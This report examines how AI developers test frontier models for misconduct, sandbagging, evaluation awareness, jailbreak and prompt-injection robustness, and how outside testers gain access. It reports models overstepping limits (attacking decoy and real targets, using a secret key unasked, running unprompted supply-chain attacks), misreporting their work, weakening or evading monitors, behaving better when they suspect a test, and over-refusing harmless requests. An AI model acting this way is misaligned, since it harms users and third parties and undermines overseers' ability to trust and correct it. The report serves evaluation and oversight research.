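OpenAI built the honeypot test after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark, and planted an easier target as a decoy in the equipment around them. Astra solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time and otherwise failed without touching the decoy. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's rate as 48%. The system card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, so readers need to know the setting as well as the rate.

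These rates probably overstate misconduct in normal use, because OpenAI chose difficult cases and switched off its production safeguards. In the workplace test, for example, the standard instructions on when to ask for approval cut Sol's rate to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%. The honeypot test used only two decoy services in one kind of hacking exercise, and OpenAI accepts that a rate of zero there doesn't show Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

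OpenAI also tested whether models report their work honestly. At maximum effort, Sol misreported what it had done on coding tasks four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was broken, Sol failed to admit it ten times as often. *Why do models task game* finds that when a model misrepresents its work, its written reasoning often contains no plan to deceive. Across many models, those that cheat more on tasks also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, which suggests a general carelessness about the truth.

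Google's Argon report assesses cheating, overreach and specification gaming (meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose) together. Google found less overreach than before, in the sense of pressing on with impossible tasks, according to thezvi, who complains that he often couldn't tell what the report's scores meant. But Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Argon agents still tried to break into a real website when an outside firm set them an impossible task.

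### Audits by another model

Staged scenarios cover only the temptations their designers thought of. In an automated audit, testers give an auditor model a short description of a situation. The auditor plays the user, simulates the environment and changes its approach as the conversation develops. A judge model then scores the transcript.

Anthropic ran 2,300 such sessions on Claude Mythos Preview across about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, a set of third-party notes on the model's system card. That is about two sessions per scenario, so a lapse that occurs once in 50 conversations would show up in a given scenario only about 4% of the time. An audit like this is therefore much better at finding kinds of misconduct than at measuring how common each one is.

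In June 2026 Anthropic rated the conduct of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's examination of the model's internal states indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressions while taking them.

Google's audits include an investigator agent that edits a scenario to find out what causes a model's behaviour. In its tests, removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" and "sandboxed environment" reduced sabotage, according to a reader's comment under *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on Google's tests. An audit score may therefore partly reflect how a model responds to particular phrases.

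A judge model may also favour models from its own family. Anthropic tested this by telling Claude models that Claude had written a transcript, and the label changed the scores its newer models gave by less than 0.2 points out of 10, according to *Section 4b* of the same notes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that evaluators from one model family may also share assumptions and so agree for the wrong reasons. A test of favouritism can't detect that. Using another company's tests helps, and Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe how Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's public models.

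### Replaying and reviewing real work

Real usage shows how a model behaves in situations that nobody invented for a test, but a developer can review it only after people start using the model. OpenAI therefore replayed past tasks with the new model. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each write a new one. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then graded any misconduct from 0 to 4, where level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

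Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the two models were equally prone to misconduct, chance would produce a split that uneven well under once in a thousand times. But the monitor flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a service's secret key and used it to read messages without asking.

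OpenAI identified misconduct by judging the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. It found that Astra's written reasoning is shorter than Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall in flags may therefore come from misconduct that the monitor could no longer detect. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that after Astra's release, OpenAI still found agents weakening their monitoring systems during real work.

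### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. This would undermine capability tests in particular, since developers use low scores to rule out danger.

Looking for signs of deception, as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro, has become less reliable. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could evade even monitors built to detect this. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. According to thezvi, Argon can also often defeat monitoring of its reasoning, but it does worse on hard tasks when it tries.

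These results show what the models can do when instructed, not that either model underperformed on its own initiative. They do make a failure to find sandbagging weaker evidence that there was none. Transformer reports that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, expressed worry about the trend and said that monitorability has "no good substitute now".

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Most developers measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of such remarks had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Their study also tested a training method that, according to AINews' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations*, cut covert actions up to 30-fold. The researchers warned, however, that the models' awareness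 of their situation could confound the results.

Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses any suspicion it doesn't write down. Anthropic therefore also examines the model's internal states, the patterns of activity inside it as it works. The software vendor remio reports on its blog that this method found signs of unspoken suspicion in about 29% of Mythos Preview's test sessions. That figure is second-hand and needs checking against Anthropic's own report.

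| Model | Where testers looked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning on OpenAI's replayed tasks | 9.6%, against 2.8% for Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning in Apollo's tests | 41.1% at very high effort and 50.6% at maximum; GPT-5.5 had 27.7% at very high effort |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's alignment tests | "significant, and not always verbalized" |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Written remarks in Anthropic's tests | Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate than in earlier Claude models |
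| Gemini 4 Argon | Google's tests | Much higher than before, according to thezvi |

Astra's rate of evaluation awareness varies from under 10% to over 50% across tests, so it depends on the test as well as the model. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra was so often aware of being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

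A falling rate would also be hard to interpret. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* suggests that spoken awareness may peak when models are capable enough to notice a test but not yet capable enough to avoid mentioning it. Astra already puts less of its reasoning into words than Sol did, so its true rate of awareness may exceed the measured rate by more than Sol's did.

### What awareness could do to a score

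An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations of some kind, but recognises 40% of the tests that imitate them and behaves perfectly in those. Out of 1,000 tests, it would misbehave in 5% of the 600 it doesn't recognise, which is 30 cases, so the testers would report a rate of 3%. A second model with a true rate of 4% that recognises only 10% of tests would score 3.6% and look worse than the first, although it misbehaves less often in real situations.

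Discarding the runs in which the model mentions its suspicion solves the problem only if the model mentions it every time. If the first model does so half the time, testers discard 200 runs and find 30 cases in the remaining 800, or 3.75%.

The example assumes that the model never misbehaves in a test it has recognised, and that in all other tests it behaves as it would in real use. There is some evidence for the first assumption. OpenAI looked for "oversight gaming", where a model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that makes the result less meaningful. It found this in some runs that its graders had marked as good behaviour, although reading a model's reasoning can't prove what caused its actions. thezvi quotes a passage in which Argon rejected a form of sabotage on the grounds that "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A model that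 reasons like this may behave worse when it doesn't expect anyone to see what it does.

According to a reader's summary under *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, however, Google's researchers found that awareness of a test sometimes made Gemini models behave less safely, for instance when a model concluded that it was being tested on its skill at deception and ought to pass. Removing certain phrases reduced sabotage, and one of them, "sandboxed environment", is also a hint that nothing is real. If the invented model misbehaved in 10% of the tests it recognised, its score would be 7%, higher than the true rate.

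Testers can't dismiss misconduct just because the model thought it was in a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute notes in OpenAI's system card that, in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then exceeded their limits. The 5% and 3% are therefore best read as an example of one possible error. Nobody has shown that awareness of being tested lowers misconduct scores by a fixed proportion, and thezvi finds evidence in both directions for Argon.

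### The companies' answers

Developers can make test scenarios more realistic. When Scale, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, rebuilt the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 at first recognised that it was being tested. Scale's *I’m Afraid I Can’t Let You Do That* describes how the testers changed the names, added routine emails and made the clues subtler until the model's reasoning no longer mentioned a test. The model may still have suspected one.

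Google has gone further with *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, which uses coding tasks in the company's real internal research code. The testers insert no flaws, because the work itself gives the model a chance to tamper with a safeguard. This removes an obvious source of artificiality, but only for one kind of work. A model that behaves well there could behave differently when working with a customer's accounts.

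Examining a model's internal states can reveal a suspicion of being tested that doesn't appear in its written reasoning, as Anthropic's work on the Mythos models indicates. Detecting this suspicion doesn't show that it affected the model's behaviour. To test that, researchers have to suppress the internal signal and check whether the model then behaves worse. The method depends on identifying the signal correctly and requires access to the model's inner workings, which outside testers often lack.

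The clearest published numbers come from comparing tests with deployment data. OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of conversations, one real and one replayed with Astra, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Reasoning about grading and monitoring was about as common in the replays as in real use. But signs of evaluation awareness appeared in the reasoning in 9.6% of Astra's replays, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations. OpenAI gives this gap less weight because several different models produced the originals.

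OpenAI then removed every task in which either model had voiced awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol, compared with 53% before. So voiced awareness doesn't explain Astra's advantage in this test, though awareness that a model doesn't voice still might, for the reason in the invented example. OpenAI also says its staff's coding tasks are a poor guide to how the model will behave for customers.

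### Whether training teaches models to pass

Even a realistic test loses value if developers train a model until it passes. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this objection after reading Anthropic's report on Claude 4. The company ran the same tests on many checkpoints and used the results to guide further training. If it stops once enough tests come out well, the model it releases is certain to have met that standard. A flawed checkpoint can meet it by chance. As a hypothetical example, if each flawed checkpoint had an independent 10% chance of passing, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of 20 passed.

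Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, has raised the same concern about recent models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) links to him when she writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Thezvi objects that both OpenAI and Anthropic base broad claims about alignment on tests of everyday use, which even a model with bad aims might pass.

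OpenAI answered part of this on 9 September, six days after Astra's release, by adding to its system card. Astra's training was complete before OpenAI built the automatic-review and warning tests, so the training can't have used them. For the honeypot test, OpenAI claims only that it did not construct training environments to target the test or reproduce the Hugging Face incident. It penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training on other tasks, and presents the honeypot result as a sign that this training carried over to the test.

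This is a good answer to the charge that Astra memorised particular tests, and the 19% failure rate on warnings suggests that Astra hasn't learned to pass every test. It is a weaker answer to Greenblatt's concern, because a model that has learned to behave well whenever a situation resembles an exercise about rules would also do well on a new one.

Other developers have addressed related parts of the problem. Anthropic's *Pilot risk report* (2025) has a section on how early alignment tests influenced training, which lets readers consider how independent the later results are. Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, because a model trained that way might learn to hide its reasoning. That protects the monitors but leaves open whether Google uses its alignment tests to choose between checkpoints. Readers need that information from every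 developer to judge how much weight to give a pass.

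## Testing safeguards and deciding whether to release

A developer can release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards stop people from using those abilities. Safety teams therefore test the safeguards as well as the model, and the company weighs both sets of results when it decides who gets access and on what terms.

### Testing with and without safeguards

Safeguards can distort a capability test. If a model refuses to answer an exam question on toxic chemistry, the marking program records a wrong answer, and the score understates what the model can do. Testers avoid this by using a version of the model that rarely refuses. They then switch the safeguards back on to see how much of the danger remains.

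*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish both results. The researchers, who work at the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, tested four publicly available models. To measure knowledge, they used multiple-choice chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

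| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Judging how dangerous a model is requires both its exam scores and how often it complies with dangerous requests. o1 and GPT-4o had similar exam scores, but GPT-4o complied with more than three times as many dangerous requests. o1 complied about as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but anyone who got around o1's safeguards or stole its weights would have a much more knowledgeable assistant than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Bowen and colleagues conclude that o1 seems safe as long as OpenAI runs it on its own servers and protects the weights, while the Claude and Gemini models might be safe with wider access.

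These conclusions only illustrate the method. FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, and it chose its cut-offs (60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance) arbitrarily. A model that complies with half of all dangerous requests may also get many of the answers wrong.

### Coverage

A coverage test checks whether safeguards respond to the whole range of requests they should stop. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) describes thousands of queries with clear criminal intent, which the company translated into several languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Russian. A second model judged whether Grok had refused correctly. xAI then repeated the queries with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around safeguards. This is good design because any rise in failures must then come from the jailbreaks, not from harder questions.

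Coverage also depends on how people use the model. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes gave harmful help when operating programs through a graphical interface, although it rarely or never did so in text chat. Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar results in the same environment, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*. Anthropic concluded that its standard training is probably less effective in such interfaces, so a good score in text chat doesn't show that a model is safe when used in other ways.

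A high refusal rate can also be a bad sign. In a research paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic pointed out that a model could score well by refusing every question about suicide, while leaving people in crisis without help. Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals alongside harmful compliance. Anthropic also warns that a model grading these tests may pass an answer containing harmful information because the answer includes a warning.

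Unnecessary refusals matter because even a filter with a low error rate can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 biology requests are malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. It stops 95 malicious requests and 1,998 harmless ones, or about 21 harmless requests for each malicious one. A company can loosen the filter for everyone, accept the complaints, or give vetted users a version with fewer restrictions.

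Google says that Argon blocks more CBRN prompts than its earlier models did, according to the Italian news site Punto Informatico. Without knowing how often Argon refuses harmless prompts, readers can't tell whether its filter is more accurate or just stricter.

### Determined attackers and long conversations

Robustness tests measure how well safeguards hold up when someone is trying to defeat them. In the Argon report, Google DeepMind assesses both how well the model resists jailbreaks and how severe they are. A jailbreak that produces one vague answer is much less serious than one that works on every request. The report's coverage tests deal with cyber attacks and all CBRN weapons, while its robustness results are for cyber attacks and chemical and biological harm.

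Google also tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or piece of code that the model will read. Argon followed such instructions in 0.7% of cases, according to Punto Informatico. That rate is low, but an attacker who planted 1,000 such pages would still expect about seven successes.

Argon's model card reports that the red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds". This wording made thezvi uneasy, and he has reason to be, because readers can't judge a pass without knowing how demanding the threshold was.

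Many safety tests consist of a single prompt and a single answer. Anthropic warned in a November paper that a model may handle the first message well and still "respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Each question may look harmless while the conversation as a whole reveals a plan to defraud someone. Anthropic therefore has one model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

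Researchers at Cisco compared the two kinds of test on 15 models. They used 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations containing 6,986 prompts, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Conversations therefore averaged 4.8 prompts. The last column of the table is calculated from the single-prompt rate, using the formula for repeated attempts from the section on capability tests.

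| Model | Attacks that succeeded with one prompt | Attacks that succeeded in a conversation | Expected from 4.8 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% | 86% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 99% |

For Claude and Grok, the extra attempts alone could explain the higher failure rate in conversations. GPT-5.4 failed about twice as often as that calculation predicts, which suggests that adapting to its answers helped attackers. Nova Micro failed far less often in conversations than with single prompts. The two tests therefore clearly differed in more than length, so the last column is only a rough guide.

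Cisco's rates are of little use for judging the danger of a weapons attack. Its tests included categories such as hate speech and specialised advice, and were run on models without the extra filters and monitoring that a company may add. Cisco recommends such protections, which it also sells.

The comparison is still a strong argument against relying on single prompts. So is the effect of Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, which cut the model's failure rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco found no mention of this kind of variation in any model card it reviewed.

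Cisco also proposes that staff review a model before deployment if its failure rates in the two tests differ by more than 15 percentage points. Eight of the 15 models would have needed a review. The rule is crude, because a model that fails equally often in both tests would not trigger a review, but an outsider could check whether a company had followed it.

### From results to a verdict

Companies turn their results into a verdict on each threshold, in terms that don't match from one company to the next.

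| Company | Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Not reached | The evidence indicates that the model lacks the ability the threshold describes |
| Google | Cannot rule out | The evidence leaves open whether the model has that ability |
| Google | Reached | The model has that ability |
| OpenAI | High | The model could make existing routes to severe harm easier |
| OpenAI | Critical | The model could open new routes to severe harm |
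| Anthropic | CB-1 | The model could give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | The model could give significant help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon |

Unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic labels, which describe the model, Google's middle verdict describes how certain the company is. Google DeepMind explained in its Gemini 3 Pro report that it allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat modelling. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards accordingly.

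Google could not rule out that Argon was "approaching" three thresholds, for cyber attacks, biological information and stealth. Its framework requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical level, but not when it is approaching one.

In September 2026 OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for cyber, the higher of its two levels, and released it with restricted access to its full cyber abilities. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1, the lower of its two levels for chemical and biological weapons. These classifications don't rank the models, because they cover different dangers and use different definitions. Even Google's critical level for cyber and OpenAI's Critical tier set different requirements, despite the shared name.

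None of the three verdicts prevented a release. They determined which safeguards the company thought it needed.

Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind treats the risk as acceptable if a model has reached no threshold. If a model has reached a misuse threshold, the company must judge that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough before it releases the model externally, but it can continue to develop the model and use it internally without that judgement. For thresholds on AI research, it must also make this judgement before high-risk internal use, because a model that can sabotage research could do harm even if it is never released.

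### What a safety case adds

A safety case has to explain how test scores support the conclusion that a release is safe, since a list of scores doesn't do that by itself. Readers can then see which step in the argument is weakest. For a model with strong cyber skills, the main claim might be that release will not add an unacceptable risk of major attacks. The company would have to support that claim with evidence on what the model can do without safeguards, how often the safeguards fail, how quickly staff would catch an attacker, and how well the company protects the model's weights.

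A safety case often depends on assumptions that no single test covers. Suppose refusal training stops 95% of harmful requests and a separate filter stops 90%. If the two fail independently, 5 harmful requests in 1,000 get through. If every request that gets past the refusal training also gets past the filter, 50 do. Both outcomes are consistent with the same two test scores, so the safety case needs a test of the safeguards working together.

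This matters for Argon because Google relies on layers of protection. Its real-time checks examine the request and the surrounding conversation, signals inside the model, and the model's reasoning, according to Punto Informatico. Thezvi adds that Google monitors accounts after launch and acts against those it finds misusing the model. He would like more detail, but Google keeps the description vague to protect trade secrets. Details of the filters could also help attackers, though a figure for how often all the layers fail together would reveal much less.

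The Argon report's assessment of loss of control has a section on key assumptions. Such a section is useful in any safety case because a reader who rejects an assumption can see which conclusion no longer holds.

### Releasing in stages

A company can also reduce risk by choosing who gets a model first. Google initially gave Argon to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, and offered them and its own teams a version without cyber guardrails. It said capabilities at this level required a phased release and that it was still adjusting the guardrails using early testers' feedback, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Google opened general access about two weeks later.

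Staged release gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers can use the same model. It also reduces unnecessary refusals, because a security engineer can get help that a public filter would block. But the version without guardrails is only as safe as Google's vetting and its partners' account security. Fairwind had 650 partners by the time Google announced Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*.

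Google announced Carbon two weeks after Argon's general release and again gave cyber experts access first. Google says Carbon builds on the same safeguards as Argon. Those safeguards could still leave more risk than before, because each failure now gives an attacker access to a more capable model. Carbon solved 54.8% of the tasks on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym, compared with 42.4% for Astra.

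### When a rival's model lowers the bar

Google's framework lets it consider what other public models already allow when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Google argues that if similar models have few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk.

The reasoning is sound but limited. If an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding Gemini protects few people and denies honest users its benefits. Google may also accept a security level below its own recommendation if it matches what others apply to models with similar abilities or risks.

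The objection is that the least careful company could then set the standard for everyone. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's finding that low-skill attackers could get past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese company's model, 98–100% of the time in every high-risk area tested. If Google released a model of similar ability, it could cite the clause to argue for weaker safeguards. That argument would be much harder to make for a model that can do things DeepSeek's can't.

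OpenAI has a similar provision. The Fortune journalists Kahn and Nolan report that, under a revision of its framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Some governance experts praised OpenAI for being open about its process, while others were alarmed. Under the two provisions, each company could cite the other's release as a reason to relax its own standards.

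A second model can also add risk even if it's no more capable than the first. It may be cheaper, reach more people or succeed where the first fails. A company that relies on the clause should therefore name the rival model and show test results for both, ideally with safeguards on and off. Otherwise, outsiders can't check whether the models are similar.

### How a biology warning disappeared

In August 2025, Google could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's critical level for CBRN weapons. In November, two months after publishing version 3.0 of its framework, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not even reached the alert threshold.

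The newer model did at least as well as Deep Think on the biology question sets, but Google had changed the standard. It said its new method was based more directly on the additional harm a model could be expected to cause in the real world, while the old one had focused mainly on capability. In its post on version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had made its definitions more precise to identify the threats that need the strictest governance.

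There is a good case for the change, because exam scores are a poor guide to what a novice can do in a laboratory, and a threshold triggered by every rise in scores would soon stop separating serious dangers from minor ones. Google also says further analysis found that Deep Think had not reached the critical level. It kept CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, so the new standard changed the assessment more than it changed the protections users encountered.

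However, Google changed its standard between evaluations of two of its own models, and the more capable model received a better verdict. Google could have addressed the suspicion this raises by judging both models under both standards. If Deep Think had also fallen below the new alert threshold, readers would have known that the change in method explained the whole difference.

In April 2026, Google added its tracked level for CBRN, which restored an earlier point at which a model needs a formal response. Six months later, Google again could not rule out a biological danger, this time under the newer standard.

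### Promises to stop

In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind said that if safeguards weren't ready in time, it would pause further development or deployment, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests, to keep a model from reaching a critical level without adequate security. Because it allowed those other steps, this was a weaker promise than a commitment to stop. Version 3.1 explicitly allows development to continue before Google has judged the deployment safeguards for misuse sufficient, though it still sets a security condition.

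Anthropic had gone further by pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the less careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

That argument could well be right about a pause by one company. But competition is also the main reason to make such a pledge in advance, because a company under pressure will find it hardest to stop just when stopping matters. A pledge that applies only when a company has a comfortable lead requires little sacrifice. Anthropic could have kept a narrower commitment, such as not releasing a model to the public until specified safeguards had passed a test, since delaying a release would set a company back less than halting all development.

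Thezvi says the leading companies' practical decisions have seemed reasonable to him so far, but that none of them is willing to commit to anything. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned over the industry's approach to safety. Thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as wanting people to look deeper than specific rules or new laws, at the companies' culture. Thezvi thinks that people determined to game a rule can always do so, but that laws and rules need attention as well as culture. Even if a company has a poor culture, outsiders can see when it breaks or rewrites a fixed rule.

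## Outside testers and who controls their findings

Outsiders can read a company's rules, but they need access to the model to check its test results, and the company decides how much access they get. OpenAI argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help confirm safety claims and protect against blind spots. They can do so only if the company's terms allow testers to find and report unfavorable results.

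### The terms of a test

The most basic access lets a tester send prompts and read the answers, as a customer can. This shows what the model does but rarely why. A tester who can also read the model's written reasoning has a better chance of telling a mistake from a deliberate breach. Checkpoints from several stages of training can show when an unwanted behavior appeared, and training records may show what rewarded it. A tester needs internal documents and conversations with staff to find out whether the company followed its own rules.

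Outside testers of dangerous capabilities, like the company's own testers, need a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. A company can switch off the filters around a model, but the model will still refuse some requests because of its training. A "helpful-only" version also lacks the refusal training.

Time and request limits matter because scores depend heavily on the number of attempts. If one attempt at a hacking challenge takes 200 requests and the company allows 2,000 a day, a tester gets ten attempts a day. The tester would need 20 days to make the 200 attempts that Google made at each challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

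A tester also has to know how to run the model well. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A tester who does that with an agent will probably underestimate what it can do.

Money and staffing affect a tester's independence. A tester that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its findings. A company that approves each member of the testing team can exclude a sceptic, although it also has good reason to keep out someone with ties to a competitor. For the public, publication rights matter most, because an unpublished finding may help the company improve the model, but people outside the company can't use it to judge how safe the model is.

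The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, compared the terms of outside testing for models from 2025. Some of its information comes from the companies' own survey answers.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest continuous access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Versions from before release | Not stated | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
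| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Helpful-only version | 2 to 3 weeks | OpenAI must approve reports on pre-release tests; testers may publish freely on the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Prompts and answers only, with filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | Google's staff write up the results |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | Helpful-only version | More than 5 weeks | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
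| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | Helpful-only version | Not stated | Testers, once the model is public |

The Institute found no mention of such testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Google gave its testers more time than OpenAI did, but shallower access. The testers chose their own methods, and Google paid them and capped the number of requests they could make. Google's experts then reviewed the material, rated how severe each harm was and wrote the reports, so readers got Google's judgement of the testers' evidence. Because Google didn't name the testers, readers couldn't check their expertise or conflicts of interest, or ask them whether the summary was fair. Google has since named two of its testers for Gemini 3, which solves part of the problem.

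OpenAI named its testers but kept the final say over what its system card included about their work. The outside tests of GPT-5 finished after OpenAI's staff had begun using the model widely, too late to prevent any harm from that use. xAI reported that its outside tests finished before broad internal use began.

### Governments, rivals and non-profits

A government institute doesn't depend on a developer's fees, and it can choose tests that the developer did not think of or did not want to run. The UK AI Security Institute did this in September 2026, when it gave a pre-release version of Astra simulated hacking tasks with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Astra completed one, unprompted, against targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra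 ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

OpenAI's own honeypot test had suggested the opposite, since Sol often attacked the decoy and Astra never did. Both results can be right, because the Institute's figure counts completed attacks, and a more skilful model would complete more even if it were no more inclined to try. But a reader who had seen only the honeypot test would have concluded that Astra respected limits far better than Sol, which is a strong argument for letting a second tester design its own test.

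Outside testers often examine an early version of a model, which may differ from the one customers get. The Institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and varied features of the test environment to see which ones mattered. Anthropic then tried to reproduce outside testers' initial findings and compared them with its own results for the snapshots and the final version, according to the Future of Life Institute. Other developers could do the same with little effort.

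Rival companies have the expertise to test each other's models and don't need a fee. Anthropic and OpenAI showed in 2025 that this could work by running their in-house tests on each other's models. However, the models were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release. Two companies that test each other also have a reason to be polite. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Elon Musk called in September 2026 for American and Chinese developers to test each other's models before release. Companies would then have to show competitors their unreleased products, which makes deep access unlikely.

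METR evaluates some models in partnership with their developers. It evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without company involvement, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought and a setup guide for the Codex agent software. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR pilot on the company's risks.

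METR also reviews developers' own risk assessments, including Anthropic's risk reports. Reviewers check whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion, and can catch faulty reasoning that further testing would not reveal. The review still depends on the company supplying accurate and complete evidence.

### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" so that they could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by promising the same at his company. People who work inside a developer on these terms are called embedded evaluators. The promise set a high standard, because an employee can look up a document without negotiating for it, ask a colleague what it means, and come across a problem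 that no outsider would have known to ask about.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour on their own. Access would let them learn about a model but not delay its release. Bogen wanted agreed measurement standards, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what testers find.

On 22 September OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training as well as before launch. According to Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026), the company named no partners and set no terms of access.

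In October the debate extended to who controls publication. Amodei had argued that evaluators should publish their key findings free of the company's editorial control, and OpenAI had also called for editorial independence. A columnist in the Financial Express nevertheless accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting independent scrutiny only as long as evaluators did not decide what the public learned. The same month, as Mother Jones reported, METR proposed that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

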